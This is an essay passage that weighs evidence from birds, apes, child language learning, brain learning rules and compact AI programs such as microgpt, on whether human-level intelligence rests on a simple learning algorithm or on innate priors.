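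Bird intelligence is limited evidence that many different learning algorithms work. *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (Stacho et al., 2020) found that fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls run in perpendicular directions, much as they do in mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals may have arrived at the same algorithm through different kinds of development. If so, few designs may work, even though natural selection found one twice. Birds also never developed science, so their abilities don't show that the last step to human intelligence is easy.

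### Culture, architecture and the target of selection

Cannell thinks culture explains most of that last step. An animal without language learns from its own lifetime and a little from watching others, and most of what it knows dies with it, whereas language lets a person learn from thousands of earlier lives. On his account, human brains are ordinary primate brains that grew larger, trained for longer and then gained this much richer source of experience, so a human raised by animals would be little more than a clever animal.

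The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved or fell ill where local people lived well, because intelligence alone couldn't replace the knowledge those people had built up over generations. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate the plant nardoo without preparing it as Aboriginal people did to make it safe, which probably contributed to their deaths.

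*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) also supports this account. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children averaged 74% and both kinds of ape about 35%. The testers were human, which may have favoured the children. But if the result is right, people start out with a particular advantage in learning from others, and most of their lead in other skills comes later.

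Culture can't be the whole explanation, because other apes don't acquire human culture when they have the chance. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their child, and she learned to say about four words. Poor vocal control explains part of that failure, but chimpanzees that learned signs never used language as children do. Some inherited difference must let human children absorb culture, whether it is a larger brain, social instincts or a change in how the brain learns.

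Yudkowsky gives more weight to a change in the brain. He attributes human achievement to a "core of generality", a way of thinking that evolution favoured because it helped with tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting rivals, but that also works for designing rockets. The breadth of human ability fits this idea. However, rocket science appeared long after people had essentially modern brains, and the slow growth of shared knowledge explains that delay more easily. Both a core of generality and culture could also be necessary.

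The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If humans lead other apes because of an architectural advance, AI systems that lack it could improve gradually and then jump when someone finds it. Cannell argues that the cultural jump happens only once, and that AI systems already benefit from it because they train on human writing. His claim that AI systems already benefit is stronger than his claim that the jump happens only once. People can pass on only what they say, write or demonstrate, and much of an expert's skill is lost when the expert dies. Machines that copied learned knowledge and skills directly would avoid that loss, so they might make a further jump.

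In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump from apes to humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology or accumulating culture, so we can infer little from their poor performance at these about what a brain of that size could do. Once such abilities began to increase fitness in the human line, selection could improve them quickly. AI developers aim for useful abilities all along, so Christiano expects them to find weaker versions first and make steadier progress. This seems a good objection to treating the ape-to-human change as a model for AI, but it is less persuasive if developers, like evolution, can spend a long time improving the wrong thing because they don't know what general intelligence requires.

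### How much apes already had

The small difference between apes and people may also be misleading because the ape was already so capable. Nielsen admits that the key to intelligence could lie mostly in the genetic information that people and chimpanzees share, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the part that differs. In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, two-year-old children reasoned about physical objects no better than chimpanzees did, which counts against his guess.

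The shared part is much larger. The constrained DNA in the genome can hold about 664 million bits, more than 30 times the roughly 20 million bits estimated for changes on the human line. Much of this DNA builds livers and bones, but it also supplies the ape's vision, memory, motor control and ability to learn from reward. Nervous systems are perhaps 600 million years old, so the six million years since the split are about 1% of their history. If most of the difficult work came earlier, we would expect the final step to be brief.

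The bird evidence weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. If crows and apes evolved high intelligence separately, the machinery particular to apes can't all be necessary. But their common ancestor already had neurons that learned, circuits that signalled reward and a working forebrain, the product of nearly 300 million years of evolution. Engineers don't inherit any of this. They may be able to write some of it in a few lines of code, but the comparison between apes and people doesn't show how much. The comparison is mainly evidence about how abruptly AI might improve after reaching the level of an ape, and it provides little evidence about how long reaching that level would take.

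## Why people learn from so few examples

AI systems need far more experience than people to learn many of the same skills. Evolution could have produced this difference by giving people either an innate prior that already contains part of what they need to know or a learning rule that gets more out of each experience. Engineers might have to recover a rich prior piece by piece, but they could find a better learning rule in one discovery.

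### The size of the gap

Nobody knows exactly how many words a child hears by age five. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists three estimates: 15–55 million, 10–35 million and 6–60 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a figure of about 50 million. Developers typically train current language models on trillions of words, according to the same paper. If a five-year-old has heard 50 million words, ten trillion would be 200,000 times as many.

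That ratio overstates the difference in learning language, because a language model also learns chemistry, law and programming from its text. It also leaves out everything a child sees and touches. But blind children learn to speak, as Yang and colleagues point out, so sight can't be essential.

The best-known figure for a physical skill is that teenagers learn to drive in about 10 hours of practice. Sutskever, who credits the point to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, discussed it with Patel in November 2025. But by 16 a person has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has already learned to judge distances and recognise cars, so the 10 hours cover only the last step. Sutskever answers that he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, even though small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

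Once a language model has trained on enough text, it too can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the circuits behind this ability develop only after 2.5–5 billion tokens, or pieces of words. That is several dozen times what a child hears by age five. The fairest comparison is therefore between how much experience people and machines need to become fast learners.

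### Two ways to need fewer examples

A simplified formula shows how a prior and a learning rule each save examples. Suppose a learner has to find the right answer among many candidates. Let p be the share of its initial confidence that it gives to the right answer, and let b be the average number of bits of evidence it extracts from each example. The number of examples it needs is roughly:

N ≈ log₂(1/p) ÷ b

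If a learner starts by giving the correct hypothesis a probability p of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and extracts b = 0.1 bits from each example, it needs about 10,000 examples. An innate prior that raised p to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would cut this to about 1,000, and so would a learning rule that extracted a full bit from each example. We therefore can't tell from the number of examples alone whether a fast learner has a better prior or a better learning rule.

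A prior reduces the number of examples a learner needs only on tasks that it fits, and it slows learning wherever it favours the wrong answers. A better learning rule should help with almost any task, including tasks that no one's ancestors faced.

### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Sutskever's argument depends on this difference. He told Patel that evolution may have given people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Robots can become dexterous after huge amounts of simulated training, but they can't quickly pick up a new skill in the real world as people do, and an evolved prior could explain that gap.

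Mathematics and programming are too recent for the same explanation. Sutskever concludes that if people also learn these quickly and reliably, they probably "have just better machine learning, period". He accepts that models already outperform the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but claims that people are better at learning them. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A second student does nearly as well after 100 hours and goes on to have the better career.

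Evolution had little time to prepare people for these skills. Under Worden's limit, selection can add at most about one bit of design information to the brain every six generations. That would allow about 15 bits since Euclid and about half a bit since the first electronic computers. Even at a hundred times that rate, selection could not have built a module for writing software.

Sutskever also listed language among the skills that evolution probably doesn't explain, but then put more weight on mathematics and coding. Those are better examples, because every known society has language and people have probably spoken for well over 100,000 years, long enough for selection to have adapted at least some of the brain to language.

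### Old circuits and skills that suit people

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that people learn recently invented skills, such as reading and calculating, by "recycling" circuits that evolved for something else. This account doesn't require a better learning rule. Readers of very different scripts use nearly the same patch of visual cortex to recognise words, in a region that otherwise helps to recognise objects and faces. Arithmetic draws on parts of the parietal cortex that handle quantity and space. When Marie Amalric and Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians in 2016, they found that advanced mathematics activated areas involved in number and space, and not the usual language areas.

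If Dehaene is right, a new skill can rely on a very old prior. A programmer might use an ancient ability to plan a sequence of actions or keep track of hidden objects. This considerably weakens Sutskever's inference. But old circuits can help with so many new skills only if they contain something quite general, such as an expectation that the world consists of parts that combine in regular ways. An engineer might find it much easier to supply a few general expectations than hundreds of specific ones.

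Recent skills are also a biased sample of possible skills. When people invented mathematics and programming languages, they kept the notations they could learn and dropped many they couldn't. Mark Changizi and colleagues reported in 2006 that the shapes common in writing systems are also common in natural scenes, which suggests that scripts adapted to the visual system. Even so, children need years of schooling to learn algebra, and many adults never become comfortable with it. Sutskever's second student, whom he based partly on someone he knew at university, was exceptional.

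A fairer test would use tasks that weren't chosen to suit people. For example, a programmer could shuffle the 784 pixels of every handwritten digit in the same way, so that each picture looked like random dots. The simple digit network would learn the shuffled pictures as easily as the originals, because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. People would almost certainly do far worse. Their speed on normal digits must therefore depend partly on how well the task fits the knowledge and abilities they already have, though they could have acquired much of this from experience.

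### Grammar that children hear little evidence for

The longest-running argument for an innate prior is Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar, called the poverty of the stimulus. Many grammars are consistent with the limited speech children hear, but children reliably settle on the same one. Chomsky argued that a general learner would have no reason to choose that grammar over the others, so children must have innate biases specific to language.

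To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple sentences might instead move the first "is" and say "Is the man who tall is happy?" Yang and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children would show them that this is wrong, and their own count is 0.22%. Yet in experiments, children aged about three to six already use the right rule.

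These percentages are less striking as numbers of sentences. If sentences average ten words, 10 million words is a million sentences, and 0.22% of those is 2,200 examples. Some rules are harder to explain this way. English speakers can shorten "When do you want to laugh?" to "When do you wanna laugh?", but they don't use "wanna" in "Who do you want to laugh?" when they mean which person should laugh. Yang and colleagues found no direct evidence for this restriction in the speech children hear, yet children seem to know it before they turn four.

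To see whether general learners could learn from similar input, the researchers trained neural networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them from transcribed speech. They gave each network pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence. The networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but further text helped them less than it seems to help children.

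The successes were also uneven. Bazin and colleagues report that one of these networks, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, chose correctly in 65% of pairs after training on 10 million words, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions like the one about the tall man, it barely beat guessing, however much text it was trained on. Yang and colleagues also built in three biases, two specific to language and one more general. These improved the networks' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the difficult cases.

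This evidence weakens Chomsky's argument, because general learners can acquire some of the disputed rules from a realistic amount of text. It doesn't refute the argument, because children still learn more from the same amount. Bazin and colleagues similarly say that such models have neither disproved the argument nor shown that an innate grammar is necessary.

Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a different kind of evidence. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up apart from one another and had no shared sign language. After new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, the pupils developed one, and younger children who joined later made it more systematic. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek reported in 2004 that when hearing Nicaraguans gestured while describing something rolling downhill, they showed the rolling and the descent in one motion. The first group of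 signers often did the same, but later groups tended to make one sign for rolling and another for going down.

The younger children could not have copied this pattern from adults, so they must have contributed something of their own. Their contribution need not have been specific to language. In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith asked adults to learn a made-up language from the previous person's attempts to reproduce it. The original words were random, but regular structure emerged over several generations of learners. Any learner with limited memory may tend to break messages into reusable parts. The Nicaraguan language also took a community and several years to develop, while deaf children who grow up without such a community usually invent only simpler systems of gestures.

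### Video games without familiar cues

In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues used a simple platform game to measure how much people depend on prior knowledge. Players had to climb ladders, avoid hazards and collect a key to open a door. The researchers changed how the game looked but kept its rules and layout. Some versions disguised the ladders and hazards, and others used textures to hide which parts of the screen were objects.

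People finished the original game in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers removed many familiar cues at once. Removing the meaning of the pictures slowed players less than hiding which things were objects or making similar things look different. A computer program that learned by trial and error was much slower than people at the original game, but most of the changes had little effect on it.

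This is good evidence that prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed at new games, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is innate. Nobody is born knowing what a ladder or a key is for, and adults have had decades to learn how objects behave. People struggled when they could not pick out objects, which fits McCarthy's view that evolution prepared children to see the world in terms of objects. But it also fits the view that infants learn to see objects through a general learning ability.

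### Putting a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network a prior and measured how many fewer examples it then needed. They used artificial languages, each a set of letter strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. They defined the prior with a program that generates these languages from a small set of operations and produces simple ones more often.

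Next, the researchers copied a neural network, trained the copy on a few strings from one generated language, and tested it on other strings from that language. They used its errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn more from the same strings. They repeated this with thousands of languages. The procedure has the same two levels as the search that Dupoux and colleagues describe.

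They then tested the network on 56 languages held out of this process. A standard network with the same architecture and learning rule needed about ten times as many examples as the specially prepared one to reach a given score. The prepared network scored close to a symbolic program that evaluates explicit rules, and learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the symbolic program took between one minute and seven days.

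The advantage nearly disappeared on real English. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. The prepared network scored 19.67 and the standard one 19.75. The gap was larger with a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, where the prepared network scored 51.2 and the standard one 57.4. The prepared network was also better at sentences with repeated structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". We would expect this pattern from a prior, which helps most when the task resembles what it was made for and when data is scarce.

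In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well and colleagues (2026) dispute that the network acquired a prior at all. They argue that a prior must keep influencing the learner throughout training, whereas McCoy and Griffiths only gave their network a favourable starting point. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They also object that the original score counted only the 25 most common strings in each language.

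In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the network could correctly predict where a string should end only if it had 38 As or fewer. With 100,000 examples, that limit rose to 45. The symbolic program had learned the actual rule, which works for any number of As.

People who understand the rule can apply it to a hundred As as easily as to ten, but this network could not. This failure matters more than the argument about the word "prior" to the question of what evolution supplied. Evolution could also have given people a favourable starting point, so the tenfold reduction in examples is still relevant. But better starting weights can reduce the number of examples a learner needs without giving it the ability to find exact rules.

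### Training on child-sized text

In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly the amount of language a child receives. The challenge has run every year since 2023, with a limit of 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. In 2025 the organisers also limited models to about ten passes through their text. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new multilingual track for the fourth round.

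One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Bazin and colleagues compare several models' scores with those of 20 paid adults.

| Learner | Words of training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 50% |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
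| One adult | Not measured | About 90% |
| Adults' combined judgments | Not measured | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It scored higher than the GPT-2 design after training on a tenth as much text, so changes to architecture and training can save a lot of data. Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points. If this rate continued, the design would match one adult at about 600 million words, which is 12 times as many as a five-year-old has heard but far fewer than a trillion.

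That projection rests on two scores, and another result makes it doubtful. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the 2025 challenge scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on vastly more text. BLiMP may not measure much of what the extra text provides. On EWoK, a test of world knowledge, most of the small models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry in the 2026 challenge that scored 59.54% on EWoK, the highest in the 100-million-word track when the paper was written. Charpentier and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

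The challenge has also tested whether the kind of language children hear makes learning easier. Many teams put simple text before harder text, but this has not helped consistently, and new architectures and training goals have worked better. Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-2 networks learned as well from 4.3 million words of conversation with children as from the same amount of Wikipedia, although another group found that a child-like mixture worked better. These results count against the idea that children learn quickly mainly because their parents give them unusually good lessons, but not against the broader curriculum that Dupoux and colleagues describe, which includes changes in an infant's eyes and muscles.

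The challenge is an imperfect comparison with childhood. A child hears each sentence once, although the organisers argue that people can learn again from what they remember. Only about a tenth of the training text for the winning GPT-BERT model was speech to children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that children differ in what they hear as well as how much, so a single word limit can't represent a typical child. Some of the latest gains also depend on larger models. *Qwenfant* (2026) reports an 11-point improvement over the multilingual baseline, but the training text was rewritten and translated by a large pretrained model that had already learned from far more language than any child hears.

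### Credit assignment and backpropagation

If people do have a better learning rule, neuroscientists should be able to find signs of it in the brain. Any such rule has to work out which of a network's many connections caused an error (the credit assignment problem). In *Brains and backprop*, Jacob Lagerros gives the example of a monkey that mistakes a stick for a snake. The monkey might be too quick to treat long things as snakes, or poor at telling wood from skin, and each fault needs a different correction.

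Backpropagation solves the problem by sending the error backwards through the same connections that produced it. For a unit j in the middle layer of the digit network, the signal is:

c_j = Σ_k w_kj × e_k

Here e_k is how far output k fell below its target, and w_kj is the weight of the connection from unit j to output k. Suppose the output for "3" was 0.4 too low and the output for "8" was 0.6 too high, and unit j connects to them with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Ignoring other outputs, c_j = 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.32. The result is positive, so the network would have done better if unit j had been more active, and the weights leading into it should change to make it more active. The full calculation also accounts for how sensitive each unit is to its input.

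Changing each number in the digit network slightly and checking the effect would take 23,860 extra runs for every picture. Backpropagation avoids those runs, so it remains practical in networks with billions of weights.

Lagerros argues that if the brain could have evolved backpropagation but learns in some other way, that would be a sign that human-level AI is further away. His argument assumes that evolution would have found the best algorithm available to it, and that the brain's advantage comes from its learning rule. But if people learn quickly mostly because of innate priors, the brain could need fewer examples even with a learning rule worse than backpropagation. The absence of backpropagation from the brain would then be weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

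Readers of Lagerros's post suggested that the more important question is whether the brain uses gradient descent at all. Backpropagation is only one way to calculate the slopes that gradient descent needs, and a system as spread out as the brain might use another. Lagerros agreed. The distinction makes his test harder to apply, because neuroscientists could rule out textbook backpropagation without ruling out gradient descent.

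### Biological objections and newer evidence

Neuroscientists have long doubted that neurons could carry out backpropagation. Lagerros reports four objections, with replies from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise the method in the 1980s.

The first objection is that the brain rarely has a teacher to supply the right answer. Hinton replies that a network can create its own targets, for instance by predicting part of its input from the rest. A person who reads "She scromed him with the frying pan" can guess roughly what the invented verb means from the other words. Language models learn in much the same way, so this objection no longer seems serious.

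Another objection is that neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, while backpropagation needs continuous numbers. Hinton answers that the average rate of pulses can represent a continuous number, and that the randomness of the pulses may even stop a network from relying too much on particular examples. A third objection is that a neuron would have to signal both what it has detected and how wrong it was. Hinton suggests that the neuron's activity could represent what it has detected, and how fast that activity changes could represent the error.

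The most difficult objection is about wiring. Signals travel one way along a nerve fibre, so errors would need separate fibres to carry them back. The formula for c_j also requires these return connections to have the same weights as the forward ones, and no one knows how the brain would keep the two sets matched.

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that the forward and return weights may not have to match. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces each weight w_kj on the return path with a fixed random number. The first error signals are therefore nearly meaningless, but as the network learns, its forward weights gradually align with the random return weights. The error signals then adjust the forward weights in a roughly useful direction. The method did about as well as backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits.

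In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did far worse than backpropagation on a harder problem, classifying a large collection of photographs. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed the gap on similar images by letting the return weights learn to match the forward ones, using only signals available at each connection. Backpropagation therefore looks more biologically plausible than it did when neuroscientists first objected to it, but that doesn't show that the brain uses it.

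In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed a different rule, called prospective configuration. In backpropagation, an error changes the weights, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the pattern of activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to preserve it. In the researchers' example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell less. Prospective configuration would adjust other connections at the same time, so the bear would still expect the smell.

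In simulations, the new rule learned better than backpropagation when examples came one at a time, when data was limited and when conditions kept changing. It also matched patterns in how people and animals learn. This makes it one of the clearer candidates for a rule that needs fewer examples. But the networks were small, and ordinary computers need many steps to find the settled pattern of activity. No one has shown that the rule lets a large language model learn from anywhere near as few examples as a person needs.

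Recordings from living brains are beginning to narrow the options. In work first posted in 2023, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues trained mice to rotate an image using the activity of eight to ten neurons in their cortex. The researchers chose which neurons turned the image towards the target and which turned it away. Signals in the neurons' outermost branches seemed to carry information about reward and error, and the direction of these signals depended on the neuron's role. A single "good" or "bad" signal sent to the whole brain would not produce this difference, but backpropagation, feedback alignment and prospective configuration could all be compatible with it. Because these neurons controlled the image directly, the experiment doesn't show how an error would reach neurons many steps away.

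In a 2025 study, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual connections between neurons in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Connections on one set of a neuron's branches tended to strengthen when neighbouring connections were active at the same time, while strengthening on another set depended on whether the neuron itself fired. If a single neuron uses more than one rule, one equation may not be enough to describe how the brain learns, though two or three local rules would still be a short description.

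### Results that would separate the two explanations

There are other possible explanations besides these two. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the brain's efficiency harder to copy. The brain also has more connections than most language models have weights, and larger models generally need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. A good test therefore has to compare learners of similar size, or at least show how the result changes with size.

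Researchers could test this by giving people and machines artificial problems whose structure matches neither everyday experience nor anything useful to human ancestors, as Dubey and colleagues partly did with their game. If people still needed far fewer examples than machines, a better learning rule would be the more likely explanation. If most of their advantage disappeared, it would probably be due to prior knowledge, and researchers would then have to work out how much of that knowledge evolved and how much was learned.

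Experiments with young animals can help make that separation. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood recreated what newly hatched chicks could see in controlled chambers, and trained a general-purpose vision network on those images. The network learned to recognise an object from new angles, as the chicks had. This suggests that at least one visual ability may need less of an evolved prior than Sutskever supposed. But chicks also continued to expect hidden objects to stay put after seeing thousands of objects do the opposite, which is evidence for an evolved prior. A network that matched chicks on both tests without any built-in knowledge of objects would be much stronger evidence for the simple-learner view.

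For language, a compact prior would be the likelier explanation if it let an ordinary network, trained by backpropagation, learn many unrelated languages from 50 million words each. A better learning rule would be the likelier explanation if networks with random starting weights needed similarly less data to learn language, programming, movement and tasks with scrambled inputs. McCoy and Griffiths greatly reduced the data needed for artificial languages but barely reduced it for English, while simulations of prospective configuration have shown gains only in small networks.

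## What AI systems built without copying the brain have shown

Language models need far more words than a child hears, but their builders specify very little of what the models learn. People who hold the simple-learner view expect this approach to work, so the models' performance is a test of that view, though learning from human writing complicates the test.

### A language model in 200 lines

In *microgpt*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy reduced a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT to 200 lines of Python. He trained it on about 32,000 first names, and it then generated new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". The model is a small transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models still use.

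The program reads a name one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. It represents each letter, and each position in the name, by a list of 16 learned numbers. It adds the two lists together and passes the result through a transformer block, which has two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier letters. Three tables of weights turn the current letter's list into a query q, a key k and a value v. The program compares the query with the key of every letter so far, itself included, and averages their values accordingly:

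a_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) ÷ Σ_s exp(q·k_s / √d)

output = Σ_t a_t × v_t

Here d is the length of the query, and a_t is the share of the average that comes from letter t. For instance, after the second "m" in "emma", a trained model might give most weight to the "e", because it helps to know which vowels have already appeared. The program makes four such comparisons side by side.

The second step is a small network much like the one that reads digits. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces negative values with zero, and reduces them to 16 again. The program adds the output of each step to its input, which makes deep stacks of blocks easier to train. A final table converts the 16 numbers into probabilities for 27 symbols: the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start or end of a name.

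The model is trained to make the correct next symbol more probable. Its error on each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the correct symbol. Guessing at random among 27 symbols gives an error of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, the model's error is about 2.37, so the typical probability it assigns to the correct symbol has risen from 3.7% to 9.3%.

Backpropagation calculates the slopes, and an optimiser called Adam uses them to change the weights. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent slopes and another, u, of their squares. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, the rule is:

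w ← w − η × m ÷ (√u + ε)

A weight moves steadily if its slope keeps the same sign and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

Karpathy's *microgpt* sets only about a dozen hyperparameters, including the number of blocks (1), the width (16), the maximum length (16 symbols) and the starting learning rate (0.01). Everything it learns is stored in 4,192 weights, which start out random.

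At 80 characters a line, 200 lines would fill 16 kilobytes, about a five-thousandth of the 83 megabytes in the larger estimate of constrained human DNA. This comparison leaves out the decoder, here the software that runs Python, but that software is a general tool for running programs and contains nothing about language.

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen doubted that a thousand lines could be enough for a program that matches or exceeds human thought, and a program that invents names falls far short of that. Karpathy's earlier program *nanoGPT* is a better comparison. It has about 300 lines for the model and 300 for training, and it reproduces a 124-million-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in about four days on eight processors. It relies on a large library of mathematical software, but most of that library exists to make the same calculations fast.

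A program shorter than Nielsen's limit can therefore learn to write English. Nobody knows whether such a program could reach human ability with enough data and computation. Nielsen also doubted that an easily described neural network would reach human ability, but the transformer makes that doubt harder to maintain. Despite his doubts, he urged researchers to act as though a very simple algorithm existed, because he thought unjustified optimism often produces more discoveries than well-founded pessimism.

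### What a frontier model adds

Karpathy lists what developers add to turn his program into something like ChatGPT, and says that none of it changes the core algorithm. They filter trillions of words of text, split it into tokens, and spread the arithmetic over thousands of processors for months. They then train the model on example conversations and reward it for good answers. Karpathy warns that the best settings depend on the model's size, and that one wrong detail can waste millions of dollars. Teams therefore run many smaller experiments before a large one.

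DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how much this can involve. The Chinese company kept the transformer but changed several of its parts.

| | microgpt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,192 | 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion in use at a time |
| Training data | 32,000 names | 33 trillion tokens |
| Longest input | 16 symbols | 1 million tokens |
| Attention | Uses every earlier symbol | Compresses earlier text in two ways |
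| Optimiser | Adam | Muon |
| Further training | None | Separate specialists, then one combined model |

Some of these changes mainly reduce computation. The original form of attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. By compressing earlier text, DeepSeek cut the computation for each new token in a million-token text to 27% of what its previous model needed.

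Others prevent training from failing. DeepSeek wanted to widen the signal that runs from block to block by carrying several versions of it and mixing them along the way. Training often became unstable when many layers did this. DeepSeek fixed the problem by making the mixing weights non-negative and having every row and column of the mixing table sum to one, so that mixing could not amplify the signal. The rule can be written in one line, but we can't tell from that how many attempts it took to find.

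DeepSeek trained specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The specialists look more like the collection of separate mechanisms that the evolved-machinery view describes, but they began as copies of the same network and differed in their examples and rewards. This fits Marblestone's suggestion that much of the detail lies in the training signals. People still had to prepare those examples and rewards for each area, which no engineer has to do for a child learning arithmetic.

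### Building knowledge in or learning it

The most ambitious attempt to write down common sense by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team entered facts and rules that people rarely state, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. After almost four decades and millions of entries, it had some commercial uses but had not become a general intelligence. One project can't show that the approach was impossible, but language models now answer many common-sense questions without anyone having entered the answers as rules.

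Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but methods that could use more computation, through search or learning, eventually did better. He concluded that the contents of minds are so complex that people should stop trying to write them down, and should build only the methods that can discover them.

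Sutton's examples favour this conclusion because each field had a clear measure of success and computation was becoming cheaper. The essay also gives little help in choosing among general methods, most of which don't work well. If Sutton is right, a short program could still produce an intricate mind, but people would have to find that program.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, became a standard example of learning without human knowledge. It started from random weights and learned Go by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Given a board position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A tree search used these outputs to explore possible moves and replies, and usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices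 and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger.

DeepMind described its Go-playing system as starting from a blank slate. Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that its programmers had built in the rules, the layout of the board and the tree search. They had also built in convolution, which applies the same weights to every patch of the board, and a procedure that used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. When DeepMind adapted the system to chess, where rotating the board changes the game, the programmers decided to leave that procedure out.

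Marcus, a psychologist, summarised the issue in a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, since it received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus supposed that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its extra built-in structure. He had no experiment to support this, but it is plausible.

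His argument works well against the blank slate, but the simple-learner view doesn't require a blank slate. The rules of Go and the tree search built into AlphaGo Zero would fit in a few pages of code, so the program shows that a little of the right structure can matter a great deal, not that intelligence needs a lot of it.

Later systems also worked without some of what Marcus listed. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) matched its predecessor at Go, chess and shogi. It still used tree search, but it looked ahead by learning to predict the consequences of moves instead of using the rules. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google used a transformer in place of convolution to classify images. After training on 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after 300 million it did as well or better. Convolution had acted as a prior that reduced the number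 of examples needed, so researchers who had enough examples could do without it.

In 2002 Yudkowsky expected AI to need a supersystem of interdependent parts. He later said he was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems", and by how quickly those systems improved with more computation. He took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he had argued in their debate. It also counts against his own earlier theory of design. But he was describing only what it takes to start generalising, and a system with a simple architecture could do that and still lack something that people have.

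### Learning unfamiliar games

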